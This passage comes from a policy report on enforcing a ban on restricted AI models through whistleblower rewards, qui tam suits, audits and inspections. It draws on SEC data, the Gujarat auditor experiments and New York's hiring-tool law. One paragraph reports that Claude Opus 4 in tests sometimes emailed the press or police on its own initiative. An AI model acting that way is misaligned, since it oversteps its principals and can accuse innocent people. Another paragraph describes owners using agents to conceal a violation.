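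The law guarantees the percentage, but the total depends on which cases the agency brings. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives totals of $600 million for fiscal 2023 and $255 million for 2024, before the fall to $60 million. One award of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 figure. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports a partial recovery in the year to September 2026, with 65 awards worth more than $158 million. Over the same year, the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it won fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). That drop will probably lead to fewer awards in later years. If an agency stopped bringing cases under a ban on AI models, its informants would go unpaid even if Congress had guaranteed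 them a percentage.

A whistleblower can start a qui tam suit without waiting for an agency to act. Under the False Claims Act, an employee hires a lawyer and files a sealed complaint against a company that has cheated the government. The Justice Department then decides whether to join. If the suit succeeds, the company can owe up to three times the amount of the false claims, and the employee receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money if the department joined, or 25 to 30 per cent if it did not.

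Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 2025, while the government opened 401 investigations itself, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam suits, including some from earlier years, produced more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* cautions that the total includes large judgments the government has not collected, such as $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen, which appealed.

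An employee of a federal contractor could already bring a qui tam suit if the contractor had knowingly and falsely certified that it ran no banned model. Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *MORSECORP, Inc* describes a close parallel. A Massachusetts defence contractor paid $4.6 million over allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

The False Claims Act wouldn't cover a company that has no government contract, because the company makes no claims on public money. Congress would have to write a new qui tam law, which would let informants sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the penalty. They could then sue even if the president chose not to enforce the restrictions, as happened with the TikTok law. However, the Supreme Court held in 2023 that the Justice Department can join a qui tam suit late and ask the judge to dismiss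 it over the whistleblower's objection. Qui tam suits may also be unconstitutional. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that the False Claims Act lets whistleblowers exercise executive power without a proper appointment. If higher courts agreed, Congress would have to have an agency pay rewards instead.

The cheapest design offers no reward and only forbids retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did this for employees of public companies who report fraud. In the condition above, this lowers $C$ and leaves $W$ at zero, so it can only persuade people who already feel a moral duty to report.

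### Whether payment brings out more reports

Dyck and colleagues compared health care, where rewards were often available to whistleblowers, with industries where they mostly were not. The government pays many American medical bills, so a health care employee who discovers fraud can often bring a qui tam suit. The researchers started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, removed small companies and suits that looked frivolous, and read roughly 800 news articles for each remaining case to work out who had first exposed the fraud. Employees had done so in 41 per cent of health care cases and 14 per cent of cases elsewhere. Across all industries, employees exposed the fraud in 17 per cent of cases, auditors in 10 per cent and the SEC in 7 per cent.

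The gap remained when the researchers accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry. But the sample contained only 27 employee whistleblowers, and health care may differ from other industries in ways the researchers did not measure. The study also covers only frauds that came to light. If rewards encouraged employees to report frauds that a journalist or regulator would have exposed a few months later, the share exposed by employees would rise without any increase in the total.

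Protecting whistleblowers without paying them did not show a similar benefit. After Sarbanes-Oxley, the employees' share fell from 18 to 13 per cent. With so few cases, the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign of an increase. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job is little comfort to someone whose colleagues shun them, or whose employer goes bankrupt once the fraud comes out.

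Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of money from the particular conditions of an industry. In an experiment by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, participants playing employees could report a manager who harmed the public by breaking the law. Financial rewards made them significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken their other motives. Because participants risked a few dollars rather than their careers, the experiment is better evidence that rewards increase reporting than of how large a reward an engineer would need.

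### Whether reports deter companies

Leder-Luis measured how spending by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, changed after whistleblowers sued over four types of overbilling. For each type, he used other kinds of care whose costs had been growing similarly, sometimes in different years, to estimate what Medicare would have spent without the lawsuits. He found that suits with $1.9 billion in settlements saved $18.9 billion over the first five years. Federal agencies spent less than $108.5 million on such litigation in 2018. Marginal Revolution's *Privatizing Law Enforcement* (2025) has reservations about comparisons across different years, because they give the researcher one more thing to adjust, but accepts the conclusion because the gains are so large.

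The gains came mostly from one type of fraud. Leder-Luis (2026), in *Fighting Health Care Fraud*, gives separate results for the four.

| Alleged conduct | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating extra payments for unusually costly patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| Promoting Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | None (spending rose by $42 million) |
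| Keeping patients in hospital for a spine procedure that did not require it | $214 million | $281 million |
| Admitting other patients unnecessarily | $172 million | $1.2 billion |

Excluding savings on payments for costly patients, the suits saved about $1.4 billion, compared with almost $1 billion in settlements. That is still a good return, but far below ten to one. Medicare also tightened its rules on payments for costly patients in 2003, so the suits may not have caused all of the savings on them, which were the largest.

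Leder-Luis also describes a study of Medicare payments to ambulance companies for carrying dialysis patients, many of whom could have travelled by other means. More than 3,000 companies billed for these rides. Civil suits had no measurable effect on the payments, criminal cases cut them by about 20 per cent, and a rule requiring companies to get approval before Medicare paid cut them by 68 per cent. The government had prosecuted only about 100 of the companies, and small operators could close and reopen under a relative's name. He concludes that whistleblower suits work against large firms but not small ones. Under a model ban, tips would probably change the behaviour of a company like DoorDash more than that of a four-person start-up.

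Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* found that companies misreported their finances less, and avoided tax less aggressively, for at least two years after an employee's allegation. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, he compared 317 public companies whose employees had complained to the government about retaliation between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because employees may tend to speak up when misconduct is at its worst. The result is still encouraging for a model ban, because a company that stops using a restricted model after a complaint has done what the government wants, even if it never pays a penalty.

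### False reports

Rewards could attract people who have nothing to report. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The agency can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five claimants that year. A mistaken tip also costs the company money if it leads to an investigation. Lee and Qin found that companies paid significantly higher audit fees after a whistleblower accused them, whether or not the allegation had substance.

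Dyck and colleagues checked whether rewards had led to many bad cases in health care and found a smaller proportion of frivolous shareholder suits there than in other industries. They did not count weak qui tam suits, though, and nearly two-thirds of the qui tam suits in Leder-Luis's health care data recovered nothing. Those suits were not necessarily false, because, as he points out, whistleblowers and judges sometimes drop good cases because of cost.

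Protection can attract false reports too. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. When employees needed only to believe they had seen misconduct to get protection, they made more true and false reports, some of the false ones to avoid losing their jobs. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Requiring some evidence reduced the problem.

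Casey and Niblett argue that qui tam suits filter out weak reports because whistleblowers lose the money they spend on a case if it fails. In their mathematical model, higher costs and smaller rewards can therefore improve enforcement. In practice, lawyers often bear much of the cost in return for a share of the award, so they do much of the filtering. A lawyer would take a well-documented case against a large company, but might refuse an equally strong one against a start-up that could pay only a small penalty.

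Under a model ban, an employee who wanted a reward could download restricted weights onto the company's server and then report the company for having them. Like the BSA, the government could refuse to reward anyone who installed the model without orders, and investigators could look for signs that the business had used it. Employees are also likely to make honest mistakes. An engineer might report a file with "Qwen" in its name without knowing that it holds a small permitted component, or that the company has a waiver.

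### Who would know about the model

The engineers who install a model usually know where it came from, at least at the time. If they rename it, colleagues who build products with it may know only the new name. Purchasing staff see bills for chips and cloud servers, but these do not show which model the company runs. Security staff may notice a large download from a repository or find the model in an inventory of the company's software. Lawyers may have reviewed its licence. Outside contractors often help install such systems, and a contractor with several other clients has less to lose by reporting one of them.

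To see how much the number of witnesses matters, suppose that $n$ people know about the violation and each has an independent chance $h$ of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is

$$1 - (1-h)^n.$$

| Chance that each witness reports | 3 witnesses | 20 witnesses | 100 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% | 99% |

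The BSA's roughly 2,500 reports in 2008 suggest that $h$ can be very low. If one American firm in five was using unlicensed software, and three people at each firm knew, roughly 0.07 per cent of the witnesses reported it. If only one firm in a hundred was using it, about 1.4 per cent did. A much larger reward might raise $h$, but the table shows that even at 5 per cent, few teams of three would be reported.

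These chances affect how large the penalty must be to satisfy Becker's condition. Suppose a company would save $2 million by breaking a ban, half of all reports lead to punishment, and investigators have no other way to find out. If 20 witnesses each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting, the penalty has to exceed about $22 million, but with only three witnesses it has to exceed about $135 million. A company can therefore weaken a ban considerably by telling fewer people about the violation.

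The formula probably understates the chance that someone on a small team will report, because it ignores staff turnover. If three people run the model and all are replaced every two years, nine people will have known about it by the end of the sixth year. Former employees also have less to fear from retaliation. But the formula overstates the chance of a report in other ways. Managers choose people they trust for a secret project, and founders who own shares lose money when their company pays a penalty. In a large group, each witness may assume that somebody else will report.

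When only three people know about a violation, all of them have probably taken part in it. A law that denied rewards to participants would then exclude every possible informant. The SEC's approach seems better, because it reduces awards for participants instead of refusing them automatically. A law banning a model could offer rewards to engineers who followed orders but not to the manager who gave the orders. If the ban carried criminal penalties, engineers would also need a promise that prosecutors would not use their reports against them.

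AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could further reduce the number of people who know about a violation. An owner could ask an agent to download a model, install it, rename it and keep it running. The owner might then be the only human witness, leaving nobody to report the violation. The agent may keep a detailed log, but someone has to know about it and hand it over. If the agent uses a hosted model, the provider could see the instructions, so the owner might prefer an agent that runs entirely on the company's machines.

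An agent could in principle report the owner. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes emailed the press or law enforcement when testers gave it broad access, told it to act boldly and showed it serious wrongdoing. A government should not rely on agents to report, because they can misread a situation and accuse innocent people, and a company that wanted secrecy could choose an open-weight agent and train it not to report.

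Most large companies could not limit knowledge of a banned model to so few people. At DoorDash, for example, too many people worked with Chinese models for the company to keep that secret for long. When the model is built into a supplier's product, the witnesses work for the supplier. Staff at a company that bought Anysphere's coding tool could not have reported the tool's Chinese base model before outsiders identified it, but Anysphere's engineers could have. A reward scheme limited to employees of the company that broke the ban would exclude those engineers.

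### Which laws cover AI whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects them when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees, but the act offers no reward. SB 53 would not protect an engineer at Airbnb who found a restricted model. If a ban existed, that engineer could rely on an older California law, which protects employees of any company who report a violation of state or federal law.

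Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to deal with a serious danger to the public, so it appears to cover staff of deployers. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill would make reporting safer for people who already want to do it, but because it offers no reward, it would give an indifferent engineer little reason to come forward.

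The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give people who report illegal exports of AI chips 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. An American company that runs a Chinese model in the United States isn't exporting chips by doing so, and the bill would not reward its staff for reporting the model. But the Commerce Department bureau that would pay the rewards also enforces the rules on foreign information technology, and Congress could let it use the same fund to reward tips about models.

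Besides the False Claims Act, a 2022 law rewards people who report violations of American sanctions. They receive 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty if the Treasury or Justice Department collects more than $1 million. If the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese developer and the Treasury's rules clearly forbade running the developer's models, an engineer who reported a business for running them could claim this reward without any new AI law.

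| Law | Covers staff of deployers? | Pays a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Apparently yes | No |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (bill) | Yes, but only for chip exports | 10–30% |
| False Claims Act | Yes, if the employer made false claims for federal money | 15–30% |
| 2022 sanctions whistleblower law | Yes, if using the model violates sanctions | 10–30% |

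None of these laws would pay an employee who reported an ordinary American company for using an unapproved American model. If Congress created such a reward, it would have to decide how to handle small penalties. The SEC, sanctions and antitrust programmes all set a $1 million threshold, which makes sense for agencies that pursue large companies. Under a model ban with the same threshold, an engineer who reported a start-up would receive nothing if the company paid a $200,000 penalty. Even without the threshold, a 30 per cent reward would be only $60,000, which may not be enough to risk a career for. Congress could instead set a minimum payment and fund it from the penalties that larger companies pay.

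## Audits and inspections

If only three people know that their company runs a restricted model, probably none of them will report it. To catch that company, a government has to send its own inspectors or make companies pay for audits. Tax, safety and environmental agencies have long done both. Researchers have tested some of these checks, but not the BSA's campaign, in randomised trials.

### Four kinds of check

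| Kind of check | Why a company faces it | What it can find | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | Officials drew the company by lot | Violations that nobody has reported | Inspectors take bribes or warn the company, and most visits find nothing |
| Inspection after a complaint | Someone reported the company | What the informant knows about, and sometimes more | Nobody complains, or the complaint is malicious or gets lost |
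| Audit by a paid outside firm | The law makes every company of a certain kind hire an auditor | What the company lets the auditor see | The auditor goes easy on the company to keep its business |
| Self-audit | An enforcer or a law demands one | What the company's own staff know or can discover | The company leaves things out |

A self-audit is the cheapest check, but its reliability depends on the company's fear that someone will contradict its findings, as the BSA's informants could. Without informants or later inspections, a self-audit would catch little except honest mistakes.

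Random inspections can reach any company, but they mostly reach innocent ones. Suppose that 2 per cent of companies break a ban, and that inspectors catch half of the violators they visit but also accuse 1 per cent of the innocent companies. In 1,200 random visits, they would catch 12 violators and accuse about 12 innocent companies. If they instead visited 1,200 companies that someone had reported, and 30 per cent of those were guilty, they would catch 180 violators and accuse about eight innocent companies. So an enforcer that inspects at random needs much better proof than one that follows up tips.

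In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a workplace safety inspector needs a warrant if the employer refuses entry. But a judge can grant one without evidence of a violation if the agency chose the business under a neutral plan, such as a lottery. Inspectors looking for an AI model would want the warrant before they arrive, because a company can delete a model in minutes.

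*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models and fine developers since 2 August 2026, and that refusing an information request is itself an offence. But these powers apply to companies that offer models, so they would not help an official find out what a bank had installed on its servers.

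### Auditors whom companies choose and pay

A government with few inspectors could make companies hire outside auditors, as it does for financial accounts. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India where highly polluting plants have had to hire certified auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

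*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which independent engineers repeated auditors' pollution measurements. Among plants under the ordinary rules, the auditors reported that 7 per cent exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would often have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

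The researchers and the regulator then changed the rules for about half of the 473 plants in the study:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
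- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The plants had good reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of them in the year before the study.

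The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if a plant can choose its auditor, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will still win business, even if engineers repeat some readings.

A government enforcing a ban on AI models could copy most of this design. Companies would pay a fee into a fund, and the government would assign the auditors and have inspectors repeat some of their work. It could also ask a few cooperative companies to keep a restricted model on a server under a different name, and check which auditors found it. The fees would have to cover the cost of an honest audit, which in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying.

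Gujarat's new rules produced better auditors but did not significantly change the share of plants that submitted no audit report, which was about 30 per cent in a given year. Plants also knew the date of each visit in advance, so they could have run their filters harder on that day. Similarly, a company that knew when its auditor was coming could take a restricted model off its servers and put it back a week later.

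### Whether more inspections help

The same economists ran another experiment in Gujarat at the same time and published it as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). For two years, the regulator roughly doubled its own inspections at half of a group of 960 plants, and it had to choose the plants for the extra visits at random. These plants obeyed the pollution rules only slightly more than the others.

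The researchers concluded that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra visits, which were random, found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. In a mathematical model based on the experiment, inspections that officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the officials had poor information.

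Random inspections worked better in California, where the state's safety agency chose some workplaces in hazardous industries by lot. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected businesses had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. Employers may have hidden minor injuries after an inspection, but that would not easily explain the larger fall in costs, because serious injuries account for most of the cost and are hard to hide.

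Levine testified that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, a figure that assumes results from hazardous industries in one state apply much more widely. A later study by the same researchers gives his argument some support. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes their study of a federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. They estimated that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using a statistical model to choose which workplaces to inspect.

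The Californian and Indian results differ partly because of what inspectors could make businesses do. A factory can often fix a missing guard rail cheaply, whereas cleaner production may need expensive equipment. The regulator in Gujarat also kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit, so a plant slightly above it risked little from another inspection. A model ban would probably resemble the Californian case for a company that could switch to another model in a day, and the Gujarat case for one that had deeply integrated a restricted model into its product.

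Both studies of targeting suggest that an agency enforcing a model ban should target some of its inspections rather than choose every company at random. It could more often inspect companies that buy many AI chips but pay little for hosted models, or that used a restricted model before the ban. But it should still make some random visits, because otherwise companies would learn what attracts an inspector, and the agency would never find out which violations its targeting missed.

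### What companies do after an audit

An audit can make a company more careful, or convince it that another audit is unlikely soon. Jason DeBacker and colleagues studied this in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (2015), using confidential records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. After an audit, corporations avoided tax more and more aggressively for a few years, then suddenly became more cautious. The researchers think the companies were acting strategically. A company that has just been audited may reasonably expect several years without another audit, and becomes careful again when the next one seems due.

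Companies seem to respond to the chance of an audit. Jeffrey Hoopes, Devan Mescall and Jeffrey Pittman compared audit rates with the tax that public companies paid, in *Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?* (2012). When the chance of an audit was 37 per cent instead of 19 per cent, companies paid nearly two percentage points more of their income in tax. The IRS did not set these rates at random, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the gap.

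The safety inspections had a more lasting effect, perhaps because a guard rail stays in place after the inspector leaves. But a company chooses its tax strategy every year, and it could similarly reinstall a deleted model in an afternoon. A schedule that guaranteed several years without another audit would therefore work poorly for a model ban. Inspectors should sometimes return to a company within months, without telling it when.

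### How often American companies face a check

The IRS audits few companies. By the end of September 2024, it had examined 0.66 per cent of the corporate tax returns for 2014 to 2022. It concentrates on large corporations, and audited 8.8 per cent of those with more than $250 million in assets for the 2019 tax year. In 2024 the agency planned to raise that rate to 22.6 per cent for the 2026 tax year, but it lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025, so the target looks unrealistic.

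Workplace inspections are about as rare. Federal OSHA carries out roughly 34,000 a year, many of them after an accident or a complaint. In 2025 the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, calculated that federal inspectors would need about 185 years to visit every workplace under their jurisdiction once, a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year. A government that audited 5 per cent of companies for restricted models would check them several times as often as it checks most of them for tax or safety.

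### New York's law on hiring tools

The closest test of these methods on businesses that use AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps choose job applicants or decide promotions. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the results and told candidates about the software. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023 and can seek fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

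The employer hires the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. For each group, the published summary must give an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and a hiring tool advances 50 men and 40 women. Dividing the women's selection rate (0.4) by the men's (0.5) gives a ratio of 0.8. Federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

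For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as job applicants would, four months after enforcement began. Each student spent up to 30 minutes searching an employer's website and its pages on job sites. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both a report and a notice.

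The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if its score outweighs every other factor, overrules a human decision or is the only thing the employer considers. Two companies can use identical software and only one may need an audit, depending on how much weight their managers say they give the score. Nobody outside a company can check whether its managers' account is true. An employer that has posted no audit could be breaking the law, have no such tool or have decided that the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

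Some employers probably did hide bad results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These auditors also said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 published ratios were below that level. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups. A lawyer might well advise withholding such a report, since publishing it could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while the city was unlikely to notice a missing report. The published results resemble the suspiciously good readings in Gujarat, but here employers may simply have withheld honest audits that made them look bad.

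Compliance still looked low a year later. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had published one. More than 98 per cent of those companies used software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law. The city kept no central collection of the reports, and some employers posted new reports over old ones at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

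The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had relied on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two in that period. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer in question.

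The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. Its officials testified on a related bill that the department was not an expert in AI and took an "education-first approach".

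Choosing the wrong companies was an even bigger mistake than reviewing them poorly. The department checked 32 companies that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed as having published audits. These companies had at least tried to comply, and the department learned nothing about the ones that hadn't published an audit.

The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations, though it had done little to look for them. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding unreported violations.

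That may change under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, more money and staff, and a new data analysis division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

The law did affect some companies without much enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools altogether, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in New York. This is disappointing for a transparency law, because nobody learns whether the tools were biased, but it would be a success for a government that wanted companies to stop using a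 restricted model.

Complaints would probably work better under a model ban than they did in New York. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether software scored the application, whereas the engineer who installed a restricted model knows about it and might earn a reward for reporting it. Empty websites could be a bigger problem, though, because a company that runs no restricted model would have nothing to publish. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring every company above a certain size to file a signed statement each year, even if it had nothing to declare. An official could then check the filings against a list of companies above that size to find those that had not filed, and inspectors could check a sample of the rest.

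### How many inspectors a ban would need

By the Census Bureau's counts, the United States has roughly 100,000 mid-sized firms, with 100 to 499 employees, and a little over 20,000 larger ones. Let $a$ be the share that the government audits each year. If a mid-sized firm takes $d_m$ days of an inspector's time and a large firm takes $d_l$, and each inspector can spend $D$ days a year on audits, the number of inspectors is

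$$N = \frac{a\,(100{,}000\,d_m + 20{,}000\,d_l)}{D}.$$

Nobody has run such a programme, so the times are guesses. A standard audit might take 15 days at a mid-sized firm and 60 at a large one, including interviews, a search of the main servers and a report. A quick check of records might take 3 days at a mid-sized firm and 10 at a large one, and a thorough technical search 40 and 200. The table assumes that an inspector spends 150 days a year on audits and the rest on training, leave, travel and legal disputes.

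| Share audited each year | Audits | Inspectors for quick checks | Inspectors for standard audits | Inspectors for thorough searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 33 | 180 | 530 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 170 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 20% | 24,000 | 670 | 3,600 | 10,700 |

Standard audits of 5 per cent of these firms would need about 900 inspectors, half the number of workplace safety inspectors that federal and state governments employ together. Audits of 20 per cent would need about 3,600. At $200,000 a year for each inspector, including support staff and equipment, standard audits would cost about $36 million a year for 1 per cent of firms, $180 million for 5 per cent and $720 million for 20 per cent. AI agents could reduce the staff and money needed by reading purchase records and searching servers, though companies might object to giving a government's AI agent that much access.

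Audits alone would deter companies only if penalties were very large. Suppose a firm saves $2 million a year by using a restricted model, and a standard audit catches half of violators. If 1 per cent of firms are audited each year, the firm's yearly chance of punishment is 0.5 per cent, and in Becker's model the penalty must exceed $400 million. If 5 per cent are audited, it must exceed $80 million, and if 20 per cent are, $20 million. At the 5 per cent rate, a firm that used the model for five years would have a 23 per cent chance of being audited at least once, but its savings would also grow over those years.

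Even the smallest programme would let the government estimate how common violations are, if it chose firms at random. If 1,200 audits found restricted models at 24 firms, officials could estimate that audits would detect such models at 2 per cent of firms, give or take 0.8 percentage points. The IRS audits a random sample of tax returns for the same purpose. The BSA never had a comparable figure for businesses.

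The government could save money by concentrating on large firms. Standard audits of 20 per cent of large firms and 1 per cent of mid-sized ones would take about 1,700 inspectors, less than half as many as auditing 20 per cent of both. But audits add more at small companies, because large firms have the most potential informants. The country has about six million firms with fewer than 100 employees, and even three-day checks of 1 per cent of them would take another 1,200 inspectors. For most of these firms, the government would probably have to rely on tips and on the companies that host their models.

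### Who could do the work

There is no official count of qualified AI auditors and no agreed definition of the term. One reason an employer might not have published a bias audit, according to Wright and colleagues, is that it was still looking for an auditor because the industry was so new. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, launched an AI auditing credential in 2025 for people who already hold certain audit qualifications. Such a credential shows that someone has studied the subject, but not that they could find a renamed model on a company's servers.

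Demand for audits rose sharply at the end of 2026. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety monitoring teams and announce timetables for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are to be in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

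The companies will hire these auditors themselves, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. A famous developer may choose a demanding auditor to protect its reputation, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Hashim and colleagues note that the FRONTIER Act, like the MONITOR Act, would also rely on outside organizations to test advanced models. If either bill became law, who assigns and pays the testers would matter as much as it did in Gujarat.

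Auditors at a frontier developer have to judge whether a powerful new model is safe and whether the company can control it. An inspector checking whether an ordinary business is obeying a ban has a narrower job, closer to a software licence audit, so more people could learn to do it. The United States has about 180,000 information security analysts, many of whom already search company networks for unauthorised software, and 900 inspectors would equal only 0.5 per cent of that number. Fewer people can identify a model that someone has renamed or retrained, and agencies would have to compete for these specialists with AI companies that pay far more. Agencies might need fewer specialists if ordinary inspectors copied suspicious files and sent them to a central laboratory.

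## Proving which model a business ran

An inspector who has copied a suspicious file still has to show what it is. Under strict liability, the government must prove that the business ran a restricted model, but not what its managers knew. In an American civil case, it would have to show that the business more likely than not ran such a model, and in a criminal case, it would have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt.

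The BSA had an easier job because it could count copies of a program and subtract the licences. A copy of Acrobat has a name and a version number, and every unlicensed copy is a violation. Counting model files would be much less informative, because one file can serve a whole company. Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS, but an inspector might find only a few stored model files.

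### What an investigator could demand

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and licences | The business, its suppliers and hosts | Which model a supplier agreed to provide | Nobody signs anything to download a free model |
| Invoices and cloud bills | The business, resellers and cloud companies | What the business bought, and when | A rented machine can run any model |
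| Software inventories | IT and security staff | Which models staff know about | Staff may have recorded only an internal name |
| Logs | The business or its host | When a model answered requests, and how many | Companies delete old logs |
| Stored weight files | The business or its cloud company | Which model the file contains, whatever its name | A customer of a hosted model has no such file |
| Testimony | Engineers, buyers and suppliers | Where the model came from and who knew | Witnesses forget, lie or never knew |

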